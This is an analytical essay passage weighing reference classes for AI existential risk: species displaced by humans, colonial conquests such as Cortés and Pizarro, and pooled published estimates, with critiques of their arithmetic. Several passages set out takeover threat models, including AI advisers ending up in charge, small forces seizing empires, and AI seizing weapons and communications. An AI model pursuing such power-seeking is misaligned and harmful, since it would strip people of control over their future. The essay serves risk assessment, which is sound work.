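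One can also read the divisor as the inverse of the probability that AI will be the kind of newcomer that humans were, assuming other kinds are harmless. If AI is certain to be that kind, the estimate is 50%. If the chance is one in eight, the estimate is 6.25%. Dividing by 450 implies a chance of about 0.2% that AI will be that kind of newcomer. Someone who puts that chance at 40% would get an estimate of 20%, which is not in the table.

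The first question seems closer to the case of superhuman AI. By definition, such a system would be far more capable than the species already in charge. Most primates have no comparable advantage over their neighbours, so the harmlessness of lemurs and marmosets seems to give us little reason for reassurance. Freitas-Groff concedes that some primates are much less intelligent than others, but suggests that leaving out clever animals from other groups, such as marine mammals, roughly offsets including them.

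The case for dividing by eight is stronger. We single out humans partly because we know what they did, and a forecaster who had met early *Homo sapiens* might not have expected them to wipe out the large animals of whole continents. It is also uncertain whether an AI system that outperforms people on intellectual tasks would have a similar effect. People who expect it to gain a decisive practical advantage will prefer the figure for humans, while those who think intelligence brings only modest power will prefer an average. Forecasters who are more worried about AI tend to put more weight on the human case.

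Intelligence may not be the right trait to average over, though. Freitas-Groff mentions two simple kinds of organism that may have caused mass extinctions. Cyanobacteria, which produce oxygen, may have triggered an ice age that covered most of the planet, and burrowing worms may have wiped out many earlier soft-bodied creatures. Neither was intelligent, but both had a new ability that changed the environment for other species.

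The megafauna took thousands of years to disappear, which further complicates the comparison with AI. Svenning and colleagues note that kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. To get a ten-year risk, Freitas-Groff estimates a 24.7% chance that, within ten years, AI will have done as much computation as all humans had by the time of the megafauna extinctions. Multiplying the 67% for genera by this chance gives 16.5%. If AI changed the world no faster than a biological species does, the ten-year risk would be close to zero.

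### Introduced predators and other human species

Introduced animals provide many more newcomers to study. Rats, cats and other mammals that people brought to islands had abilities the local wildlife had never encountered, though they were not necessarily smarter. Freitas-Groff uses research by Tim Blackburn and colleagues to estimate that each additional mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced herbivores had no measurable effect. A second estimate, which covers the extinctions a typical invasive mammal will eventually cause, is about 0.3%.

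These rates are far below 50%, partly because each measures the effect of a single newcomer, and many islands received several. If ten predators each brought an independent 0.6% risk, the combined risk would be nearly 6%. The rates may also be somewhat too low, because the data omit birds that died out before any naturalist recorded them. Still, this record of many arrivals suggests that unfamiliar newcomers often leave most of the species around them alive.

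Other human species might be a closer match for our position than birds or mammoths. They used tools and competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same food and shelter. Freitas-Groff left them out of the tables because the evidence was too unclear, but has estimated that our species drove perhaps one of about 18 (5.6%) to extinction, most likely the Neanderthals.

This rate is low in large part because the 18 species include many that died out before *Homo sapiens* existed or could have reached them. Those species provide no evidence about what happens on contact. Only a handful probably survived into the period when our species was spreading across Eurasia, including the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and perhaps the small-bodied people of Flores. All of them are now extinct. Assuming there were four, the rate is 25% if humans eliminated one and 100% if they eliminated all four.

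The outcome is also hard to classify, because Neanderthals and Denisovans interbred with our species and many people alive today carry some of their DNA. Freitas-Groff doesn't count absorption into a larger population as extinction in the relevant sense. Some research attributes most of the disappearances to climate. Because the cases are so few and their causes so uncertain, this comparison supports almost any probability from a few percent upwards.

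### What happened to the survivors

Bostrom's argument is about dependence, so the species that survived are at least as relevant to it as those that died out. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman et al., 2023) uses the genomes of 139 living megafauna species to reconstruct their population histories, and finds that 91% of them declined. It estimates that the total number of large wild animals has fallen by 92% to 95% over the past 50,000 years.

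The decline has continued. Freitas-Groff cites an average fall of 69% in monitored wildlife populations since 1970. Svenning and colleagues calculate that conservationists now class about 47% of living mammal species over 10 kg as threatened with extinction.

Humans have also taken much of the space. Freitas-Groff reports that humans use 50% of land (the figure properly refers to habitable land) and 15% of the Earth's whole surface. By weight, humans and their domesticated animals make up 4% of animal life but only 0.016% of all life, most of which is plants and microbes. As with extinction, the newcomer's share depends on what else we count.

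Freitas-Groff's lowest estimate of the share of resources that a newly capable species eventually controls, 0.0000000154%, looks like an error. It equals 0.016% divided by eight, 450, four and 72 in turn, although these divisors are alternatives. Dividing by 450 alone gives a share about 2,300 times higher. The apparent error has little effect on the arithmetic mean (12%), but it lowers the geometric mean (0.028%), which is much more sensitive to tiny values.

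Some animals have recovered where people allowed it. Since the 1960s, Europe's grey wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% and its European bison population by more than 16,000%, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance of wildlife. These recoveries still support Bostrom's point, because the wolves did nothing to change people's attitudes, and some people are now calling for strict limits on large predators. Cattle also depend on humans. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct, while cattle number more than a billion and have almost no control over how they live or die.

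For large animals, displacement by the newcomer was much more common than extinction. If half the species died out and nearly all the others came to depend on human decisions, the rate of dependence is close to 50% of all species and 100% of survivors. These rates don't translate directly into a probability of human disempowerment, because gorillas never planned their future or governed themselves and so had no control of the human kind to lose. Some wild animals, such as rats and mosquitoes, have also escaped dependence and thrive despite constant efforts to get rid of them.

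### Does greater intelligence bring control?

In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that the comparison with humans and chimpanzees is suggestive, but points out that a difference in intelligence is not enough to give one species power over another. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice.

The history of other human species supports Carlsmith. Svenning and colleagues note that earlier humans were capable hunters of large animals, but that severe extinctions across whole continents came mainly with the expansion of *Homo sapiens*. They attribute the difference to population density and culture. Humans may have become so powerful because they could build up knowledge and technology over generations, an ability that accounts for little of a chimpanzee's advantage over a mouse.

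People who accept the gorilla argument can reply that AI would start on our side of that divide. It can learn from the written record of human knowledge and share what it learns by copying, without raising and teaching a new generation. On this view, the comparison with chimpanzees and mice shows only that small advantages don't bring control. But humans, unlike mammoths, can recognize a threat, discuss it and coordinate a response. This seems to me a reason to expect less than the 50% rate, though I can't infer from it how much less.

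Another objection is that the causes are too different, since humans killed animals through hunting and disease, and AI would presumably do neither for the same reasons. Freitas-Groff answers that in each case a species expanded into an environment and used it without regard for its neighbours, which AI might also do. That answer supports the general danger but not the exact rate. The heavy losses among large animals and light losses among small ones suggest that the number killed depended a great deal on how people used their environment.

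The most important difference may be that humans design AI, whereas gorillas had no control over how humans evolved. Freitas-Groff says this could make the species figures too high, but leans slightly towards thinking they are too low because AI might be able to improve itself. Developers can select for systems that obey them, as breeders did when they turned wolves into dogs. The record of domestic animals is reassuring, but all of them are less capable than their breeders in the ways that matter for control.

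How much design helps depends on whether developers can choose an AI system's goals or only reward behaviour that looks right. Freitas-Groff notes that machine learning selects for intelligence indirectly, as evolution did. Selecting an animal for a purpose can also go wrong. In the 1880s, settlers released stoats in New Zealand to control rabbits, knowing that stoats were good hunters, and the stoats devastated the native birds. Unlike those settlers, developers can test a system before releasing it and retrain it if it misbehaves.

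A forecaster can account for design by estimating the chance that it works. If developers have a 90% chance of building AI that won't endanger humanity, and the 50% human-arrival rate applies only when they fail, the estimate falls to 5%. If their chance of success is 50%, it falls to 25%. The 5% is close to the 6.25% for an average great ape, but it comes from quite different reasoning, and only evidence about AI development could show whether 90% is realistic.

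## Contact between colonizing and colonized societies

The people of Mexico and Peru lost to Spanish expeditions in the sixteenth century even though, unlike mammoths, they could negotiate with their attackers and copy their weapons. For this reason, some people who think about AI takeover prefer colonial contact to the animal record as a comparison. Both sides were human and presumably about equally intelligent, so the result depended on technology, organization and experience. An AI system might have an advantage in all three.

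### Three conquests by small forces

The best-known argument of this kind is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The conquistadors started with very little and had no god-like technology. Their cases are meant to refute the view, which Kokotajlo described later that year in a talk called *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that an AI system starting out in one laboratory with little money and no army would need god-like technology to defeat the rest of the world combined.

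Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés destroyed his ships so that nobody could retreat, then marched inland, fighting some of the peoples he met and recruiting others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, warily received the Spaniards in the capital. They took him hostage and governed through him for several months.

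The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish authorities in Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest Cortés. He left 200 men to guard Moctezuma, marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals and added the survivors to his army. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the capital massacred a group of nobles at a festival, and the city rebelled. After Cortés returned, the Aztecs trapped his whole force in the palace. In the summer of 1520, the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Moctezuma was dead by then. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards murdered him, though they blamed his subjects.

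The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, a rival city-state, and organized a general uprising. Smallpox spread through the region and killed people on both sides. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Cortés won. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

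Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. At a meeting that was supposed to be peaceful, his men ambushed the emperor's retinue and captured him. The Spanish ruled through him, killed him and then ruled through others, but they did not end all resistance until 1572. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had the more limited goal of seizing important ports around the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and by 1513 he had completed a plan he had helped draw up in 1506. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and he did not benefit from plague or civil war.

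Kokotajlo concludes that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, and says that the three cases don't prove anything about AI. They are counterexamples to the claim that takeover requires overwhelming power, but we can't infer from them how often such attempts succeed.

It is also unclear how modest the Spanish technical lead was. Kokotajlo points out that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. But the Aztecs and Incas had no horses or steel, and some military historians think a Roman army could have beaten them too. Kokotajlo's follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, ranks horses as the most important technology and suggests that Cortés might not have won without the boats his men built on the lake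 around Tenochtitlán. If the gap was that large, only Afonso's campaign supports the claim about modest advantages, and his ships were much better than his enemies'.

### Attempts that failed

People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they succeeded, so critics suspect that the cases are cherry-picked. Kokotajlo replies that three conquerors from the same corner of Europe succeeded within about thirty years, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so there were few similar targets that others could have tried and failed to conquer. Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso before starting the post, but predicted that a third case would exist and then found one. This is some evidence against pure luck. But Kokotajlo was looking for another successful conqueror, so the search can't show how many others failed.

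When someone at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Adding Cortés and Pizarro gives two successes in 8 to 14 expeditions, a success rate of 14% to 25%. If we count empires instead of expeditions, the rate is 100%, because both of the large ones fell.

The second way of counting may be more relevant to the defenders, who had to defeat every expedition. Maya fighters drove off a Spanish expedition in 1517, another explored the coast in 1518, and Cortés arrived in 1519. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. Someone who expects many AI systems to have an opportunity to seize power should therefore worry even if each one would probably fail. The AI systems' attempts might not be independent,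 though, because people could learn from early failures and make later attempts harder.

A critic who replied to the follow-up post lists other failures. The Spanish did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China.

### How many countries lost their independence

Including countries that Europe never colonized avoids choosing cases by their outcome. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) classifies 111 non-European countries with more than half a million people. Western European powers colonized 92 of them (83%) at some point. The other 19 include China, Iran, Japan, Thailand and Turkey.

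Of those 19, seven in Central Asia and the Caucasus lost their independence to Russia, and Korea and Taiwan lost theirs to Japan. Counting these nine as colonized brings the rate to 91%. In a stricter count by Max Fisher of Vox, quoted by The Society Pages, only Japan, Korea, Thailand and Liberia escaped European colonialism completely. If those were the only four of the 111 to escape, the rate would be 96%. But Fisher counts countries that came under European influence as not having escaped, and he counts Korea as having escaped even though Japan ruled it for 35 years.

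Ethiopia is also hard to classify. It defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, but Ertan and colleagues count it as colonized because Italy occupied it for five years from 1936. Counting it as not colonized lowers the 83% by less than a percentage point.

The choice of unit matters more. Colonizers drew many of today's borders, so counting by present-day country can turn one conquest into several cases. Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire counts at least three times because the empire included most of what are now Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia. Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies by region* (2023) also counts by present-day country and covers only eight colonial powers. Because a few neighbouring European states did nearly all of the colonizing, one could argue that the 111 countries are a single case, like the hundreds of large animal species that all faced the same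 newcomer.

The 83% also isn't a success rate for small forces, because many of these countries fell centuries after Cortés, to states with far more soldiers and money than he had.

### Deaths and extinctions

Far fewer societies lost most of their people than lost their independence. The worst losses were in the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and that the population had fallen by about 90% by 1600. Estimates of the 1492 population range from about 8 million to more than 100 million, but most researchers accept that the population fell by well over half.

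The Americas have 26 countries with more than half a million people. Native populations also fell by more than half in Australia and New Zealand. If all 28 of these countries are in the sample and each lost most of its native people, the rate is 25%. This figure is rough because it applies a continental average to every American country and leaves out peoples elsewhere who suffered similar losses, such as the Herero in what is now Namibia.

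Complete extinction was rarer still. None of the 111 countries in the sample clearly lost its whole native population without any descendants, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.4%. Spanish rule destroyed Taíno society on the large Caribbean islands within a few decades. Counting Cuba, Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica as extinctions would make the rate 3.6%, although many people in the region still have some Taíno ancestry.

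| Outcome | Countries out of 111 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The native population died out | 0 to 4 | 0.4% to 3.6% |
| The native population fell by more than half | about 28 | 25% |
| A Western European power took control | 92 | 83% |
| A Western European power, Russia or Japan took control | 101 | 91% |

Someone who uses the 83% as a probability of extinction would overstate the rate by a factor of somewhere between 20 and 200.

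Extinction looks much more common if we count peoples instead of countries. The anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro listed 230 indigenous groups that existed in Brazil in 1900 and found that 87 (38%) had disappeared by 1957. Many such groups had only a few hundred members, so a single epidemic or massacre could destroy one. Some survivors joined other groups. Humanity is far larger and more spread out, so the country figures seem a better guide to the chance of human extinction.

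### Whether the loss was permanent

Most colonies eventually became independent, so not all of the 92 count as cases of disempowerment. In most of Africa and Asia, independence returned power to the descendants of the people Europeans had conquered. Elsewhere, as Ertan and colleagues point out, the colonizers' descendants were often the ones who gained independence, so colonization "was never really reversed". Those are largely the 28 countries that lost most of their native people. A rate that counts only lasting losses is therefore closer to 25% than to 83%.

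Ertan and colleagues also cite a stricter measure of replacement. In 11.5% of the world's countries, less than a tenth of the present population's ancestry comes from people who lived there in 1500. These countries include a few islands where nobody lived before Europeans arrived.

The 25% could be too low for AI. Colonies regained independence from empires that two world wars had exhausted, often under leaders who had studied in the colonizers' universities. It's hard to see why AI systems would weaken in a similar way. Colonizers also treated people differently depending on whether they needed their labour. They needed it in India and most of Africa, where the local population remained the large majority. In Australia they mainly wanted land, and they drove people off it. An AI system that could do all of its own work would be more like the settlers in Australia.

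### Disease and local allies

Old World diseases caused most of the deaths in the Americas. Matthew Barnett and other critics argue that disease also explains the conquests better than Spanish skill or technology does. For example, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir, leading to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo responded by adding a caveat that such conquests are possible "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

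Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In Mexico, smallpox killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs, and Cortés had governed through Moctezuma for months before it arrived. Even if disease had killed 90% of the population, the Spanish would still have been vastly outnumbered. The follow-up post puts Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%.

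That range doesn't settle much, because if the chance was only 10%, Cortés would probably have failed without smallpox, roughly as the critics believe. Counting survivors may also understate the damage, because a society that loses most of its people can lose its leaders and its ability to organize. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans without bringing down their states, but Europe did not face an immune invader at the same time.

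Disease has much less effect on the overall rate of lost independence. Without the 28 countries in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand, the sample has 83 countries, of which Western European powers colonized 64, or 77%. In Africa, disease hindered the colonizers, and Ertan and colleagues find that places with more malaria lost their independence later. But disease probably accounts for most of the 25% rate of population collapse. A forecaster who thinks AI would bring nothing like smallpox should therefore discount that figure heavily but change the 83% rate of lost independence only slightly.

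Another objection is that the Spanish did only a small part of the fighting. Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. A critic of the follow-up post argues that Cortés and Pizarro relied on such allies to bring down new and very unpopular empires. Kokotajlo sees this as a normal part of conquest. The talk describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory attracts allies for the next battle. Kokotajlo imagines AI takeover starting in a similar way, as a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, and the advisers end up in charge.

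I find this reply fairly convincing, because the Spanish, not the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico. But the change was gradual. The Spanish left many local rulers in place, relied on existing tribute systems, and treated Tlaxcala better than its neighbours, so a Tlaxcalan in 1522 could reasonably have thought that Tlaxcala had won.

### How some societies stayed independent

Ertan and colleagues also found that Western Europe was less likely to colonize countries that had a longer history of farming and organized states and more advanced technology in 1500. The same was true of countries farther from Europe, especially over land. By the researchers' measure, these factors, together with latitude and malaria, explain over half of the variation in which countries Europe colonized. Early development alone explains about a quarter. The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan,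 Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), adds that more developed societies that were colonized tended to be colonized later.

The 83% is therefore an average over gaps of very different sizes. In 1500, the Ottoman and Ming empires had technology close to Europe's, and Europeans could not easily dominate them. The Sultan of Oman took Oman back from the Portuguese in 1650. Mughal India was also close to Europe's level at first, but Britain conquered it after the gap widened. Someone who expects AI to have only a small advantage over people should use a rate below 83%, or above 83% if they expect a large and growing advantage.

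Having time to learn about the colonizers also helped societies resist them. Japan kept nearly all Europeans out for two centuries but followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese traders at Nagasaki. When American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, it industrialized quickly enough to stay independent. Ethiopia bought modern rifles before the battle of Adwa. The Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs, while Pizarro had interviewed Cortés about it. People have been discussing AI takeover for decades, so in this respect our position is more like Japan's than the Incas'. However, Japan also had decades to catch up.

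Thailand stayed independent partly because Britain and France let it serve as a buffer between their colonies. Rivalry between AI systems might protect people in the same way, but rival European powers also divided most of Africa among themselves without giving Africans a say.

### Why this class is missing from published estimates

No published estimate of AI risk appears to use a systematic rate from colonial contact. Kokotajlo doesn't offer one. Freitas-Groff considered including the disappearance of indigenous peoples, using figures such as a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but left it out because much of what those figures measure is absorption or assimilation.

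This is a good reason not to use the language figure as a rate of extinction, since a language can die out while its speakers' grandchildren do well. It is a weaker reason to leave colonization out of the estimates of how much AI would control, because conquerors take land and power whether or not the people they conquer assimilate. None of the classes Freitas-Groff uses for those estimates is based on one society conquering another.

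Assimilation might also be impossible with AI. Conquered people could marry into the conquering society, learn its language and sometimes gain a share of its power, but humans could not join a population of AI systems in the same way. A forecaster using this record therefore has to decide whether to count peoples who survived through assimilation as survivors.

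## The classes compared on the same outcome

The records of inventions, species and colonies measure different outcomes over different periods, so their percentages can't be compared directly. In 2023, Freitas-Groff tried to solve this problem by using five reference classes to estimate the same quantity, the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years. The classes are past technologies, species displaced by newcomers, threats that scientists have studied (such as asteroids), the harm that AI systems have done so far, and the rate of serious defects in consumer products.

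| Reference class | Average chance of extinction within 50 years | Highest single estimate | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.056% | 38% |
| AI incidents so far | 0.07% | 0.52% | 3% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 58.5% | 3% |
| Past technologies | 3.9% | 6.3% | 3% |
| Species displaced by newcomers | 6.7% | 67% | 53% |

Each average combines several estimates. Freitas-Groff starts by weighting them equally, then reduces the weight of near-duplicates and occasionally gives extra weight to an estimate that seems especially relevant. Among the classes, species get the most weight, followed by known threats. The other three get far less because Freitas-Groff considers them much less informative. The percentages in the last column are approximations calculated from the published averages, and they very nearly reproduce the overall fifty-year figure of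 3.75%.

With these weights, the species class contributes about 95% of the pooled 3.75%, and the other four classes together add about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who rejects the comparison with species therefore has almost no reason to accept the pooled figure.

Freitas-Groff calls the work a "rough, non-academic exercise", admits being a bit loose about the exact model, and recommends adjusting the results in light of other arguments. The species average also differs between the summary (6.7%) and the detailed section (8.2%), and using 8.2% would raise the pooled figure to about 4.6%.

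### AI incidents and product defects

For the AI incident class, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that AI kills 8 billion people by fitting standard probability curves to deaths in the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms linked to AI systems. At most a few dozen of the incidents had killed anyone, and none of the curves passed a test of how well it fitted the data.

The result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. A normal curve gives a probability of effectively zero. A Pareto curve, which makes very large death tolls rare but not vanishingly rare, gives between 0.12% and 0.52% over fifty years. The lower figure is based only on people AI killed directly, while the higher one also includes people it killed indirectly or helped repress. Freitas-Groff considers this class uninformative about extinction and expects future systems to be more dangerous than those in the database.

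The same data show how a small risk per system can add up when many companies build one. Freitas-Groff counted "critical" incidents, in which AI killed or nearly killed many people, or seriously disrupted a country or the world. About 0.03% of AI companies since 1982 had a reported critical incident, compared with 11% of major AI companies. If each company's risk were independent, a rerun of all their histories would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one critical incident. Independence is unrealistic, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges, because companies copy each other's methods and learn from each other's accidents, but small risks can still add up without it.

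The product class treats a dangerous AI system as a defective product. Car makers recall 58.5% of models within fifty years of production, and 8.2% for faults that could kill someone. About 1.35% of new drugs leave the market because of safety problems. The lowest figure, about 2 in 10 billion, is a rough estimate of the chance of dying from recalled meat.

None of these is a rate of extinction. A recall usually means that the maker found a fault in time to repair most of the cars, and Freitas-Groff treats even the rate of recalls for deadly faults as an upper limit on the rate of defects that could end humanity. Recall rates also rise when regulators become stricter, so an industry can get safer while its record appears to get worse. Dropping these two classes would change the pooled figure only from 3.75% to about 3.9%.

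### Two ways to average the same numbers

The 3.75% is an arithmetic mean. Freitas-Groff also calculates a geometric mean of the odds from the same inputs and gets 0.03%, less than a hundredth of the arithmetic mean.

Suppose one estimate of a risk is 10% and another is 1%. Their arithmetic mean is 5.5%. To find the geometric mean of the odds, we first divide each probability by the chance that the event doesn't happen, which gives odds of 1/9 and 1/99. The square root of their product is about 1/30, which is a probability of 3.2%.

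The two results are fairly close because the estimates are close to each other. If the lower estimate falls from 1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.0%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.033%, about a hundredth of what it was. A geometric mean depends on the ratios between estimates, so a single tiny estimate can greatly reduce it.

Freitas-Groff's classes contain many tiny estimates. The choice of mean also affects the result twice, because Freitas-Groff averages the estimates within each class and then averages the classes. Using arithmetic means within the classes and a geometric mean across them would give about 0.4%, so the choice at each step changes the result roughly tenfold.

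One of the known threats is a collapse of the vacuum of space, which would destroy everything. Its listed probability is at most 1 in 10^660 a year. Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next most extreme estimate before taking a geometric mean, and seems to have treated this number as a zero. Had the number been used as listed, with all 16 threats weighted equally, it would have lowered the class's geometric mean by about 40 orders of magnitude. It's hard to see why speculation about the vacuum should affect an estimate of AI risk.

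Replacing zeros can also push the average up. For AI incidents, Freitas-Groff's table lists a geometric mean of 0.139%, above both the arithmetic mean (0.07%) and the maximum (0.104%). The geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic mean because the many zeros are replaced with a positive number only in the geometric mean. The 0.104% appears to be a ten-year maximum in a fifty-year table, and the correct figure is the 0.52% shown above.

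*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean with the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is 5.5%, halfway between the two estimates, and the geometric mean would understate it.

One argument for the geometric mean is that it has tended to be somewhat more accurate than the arithmetic mean on forecasting questions with known answers. Another is that it gives the same result whether forecasters combine their estimates before or after updating on new evidence, provided they agree on how strong that evidence is.

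However, those tests combined the views of people who had each considered the question as a whole. The rate of asteroid strikes, by contrast, isn't based on anything we know about AI, so its tiny value is not an informed opinion that AI is safe. It seems more natural to treat each reference class as a model that might apply to AI, and to weight it by the chance that it does. That favours the arithmetic mean, and makes 3.75% a better summary of these classes than 0.03%. It doesn't make 3.75% a good estimate of the risk, because the weights are still a matter of judgment.

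### Governments, corporations and the share of resources

Freitas-Groff separately estimates the share that AI would control of the resources otherwise available to humans. The overall range is 5% to 60%, far above the pooled figures for extinction. The estimates come from the resources humans took from other species, how often inventions transform society, forecasts of automation, and the power of governments and corporations.

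Freitas-Groff includes governments and corporations because they combine many minds and can achieve things no individual could, which arguably makes them the only superhuman intelligences so far. Government spending is 44% of the US economy, and governments employ 18% of workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Corporations hold more than half of global assets by one measure. The highest figure is the 99.9% of people who are citizens of a state. The weighted average is 40%. Freitas-Groff halves this to 20% for the first fifty years, giving equal weight to AI gaining resources very quickly and to AI gaining almost none in that time.

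These figures mix different kinds of control. A state does not control its citizens the way a company controls its factories. People also own the corporations and, in democracies, elect the governments. Freitas-Groff points out that it is hard to separate an organization's resources from those of its members, and that people hand over resources to organizations more willingly than they might to AI.

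The automation forecasts raise a similar problem. Extrapolating them gives AI about 50% to 70% of work or economic output within fifty years, and nearly all of it eventually. But a machine can do a job without deciding what the job is for. If AI systems ran 60% of the economy and reliably followed instructions from their owners and from elected governments, people would still be in control.

People could also lose control to AI that has only a small share of the world's resources. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI seizes 10% of those resources, including the world's weapons and communications, and a 50% chance that it seizes nothing. Its expected share is only 5%, but the chance of disempowerment could be close to 50%. Freitas-Groff suggests that the overall risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment should fall between the extinction estimates and the resource estimates. The extinction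 estimates do set a lower limit, but the example shows that the overall risk could be higher than the resource estimates.

The published averages for control also need correcting. Freitas-Groff gives a fifty-year arithmetic mean of 16% and a geometric mean of 26%. But the geometric mean is only 0.8% over ten years and 3.3% over the lifetime of an AI system. If the class weights stay the same, the fifty-year figure should fall roughly between those two, so the 26% is probably an error. The automation figures also contain an error, since the average, 30.5%, is below the lowest estimate that supposedly went into it, 34.3%. The conclusion that AI control is more likely than extinction may still be right, but a range of 16% to 26% makes the control estimates look much more consistent than they are.

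### Death tolls short of extinction

Nobody appears to have repeated Freitas-Groff's pooling since. The closest later attempt is *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, in which the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt looks at events that killed a large share of humanity and at the extinction of other species. He calculates separate rates for different death tolls but doesn't combine the two classes into a single figure for AI.

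Seventeen events on record killed at least 1% of the people alive at the time in less than a decade. Four were wars, eight were famines and five were epidemics. Eleven happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt finds that the frequency of these catastrophes is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people they kill, so the rate for events that kill 10% is about 0.2% a year. The 0.2% figure relies on the fitted curve, because the only two events that killed more than 10% were the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth.

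Over fifty years, these rates imply a 64% chance of an event that kills at least 1% of humanity and a 10% chance of one that kills at least 10%. A forecaster who says "catastrophe" without giving a threshold could therefore report either number from the same history.

Extending the curve to a death toll of 100% gives a rate of 0.02% a year, or 1% over fifty years, which seems too high. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been less than one in a hundred million billion. Living conditions were very different for most of that time, and only survivors can do this calculation, but odds that low still suggest that the curve drops steeply somewhere between the Black Death, which killed 27% of humanity, and extinction. The highest estimate among Freitas-Groff's known threats, the 0.056% for bioterrorism, also comes from extending a curve to 8 billion deaths,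 and may also be too high for the same reason.

There is a practical reason to expect such a drop. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a process that devastated the world's institutions would still need a further way to kill all the survivors. An epidemic slows down when the remaining people live far apart, and a war usually ends when one side can no longer fight. The paper adds that extinction could happen without civilization collapsing first, so the rate of past collapses doesn't set an upper limit on the risk from AI.

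Steinhardt uses history mainly to identify what makes something dangerous. Many technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe on this scale, so being a new technology is not enough to put AI far above the base rate. The historical causes were mostly large natural events, new organisms that copy themselves, and organized groups of people seeking land or power. AI resembles the last two, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data, and perhaps coordinate and seek power. These similarities are a reason to weight some reference classes more than others, but Steinhardt doesn't calculate how much more.

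*A model based approach to AI existential risk* combines a detailed model of how AI might cause a disaster with outside-view estimates, and lets the user choose how much weight those estimates get. The people who discussed it recommended giving them more weight than the default setting does.

### Changing one choice at a time

To see where the spread comes from, we can change one choice and hold the others as constant as the data allow.

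| Choice | Comparison | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Known threats or species, both averaged arithmetically over 50 years | 0.0054% | 6.7% | about 1,240 |
| Denominator | Megafauna species lost per primate species, or lost when humans arrived | 0.11% | 50% | 450 |
| Outcome | Native population died out, or a Western European power took control, in 111 countries | 0.45% | 83% | about 185 |
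| Averaging rule | Geometric or arithmetic mean of all five classes | 0.032% | 3.75% | about 116 |
| Prior | One in a thousand, or Jeffreys, with nine kinds of threatening invention | 0.10% | 5.0% | about 50 |

The choice of class changes the estimate most. This holds without averaging, since the highest estimate for species is also about 1,200 times the highest for known threats. The choice of denominator ranks second, though it could arguably rank first. Estimates in the species table vary by a factor of about 1,900, but they differ in the group of animals as well as the denominator.

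The ratios depend on which alternatives we allow. The prior comes last only because the comparison stops at one in a thousand. With a prior of one in a million, nine cases without a failure would leave the estimate at about one in a million, and the ratio would be about 50,000. We can't rule out such a prior using a class with no failures unless the class has a great many cases. We also can't multiply the ratios to get a total spread, because they overlap. For example, the species average of 6.7% includes estimates that Freitas-Groff divided by 450.

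The order is different if we ask what would change the pooled 3.75%. The prior hardly matters, because past technologies have little weight. Switching from the Jeffreys prior to one in a thousand lowers the pooled figure only to about 3.6%. Modest disagreements about class weights don't matter much either. If species and known threats swapped weights, the result would be 2.7%. But removing species would lower it to 0.4%.

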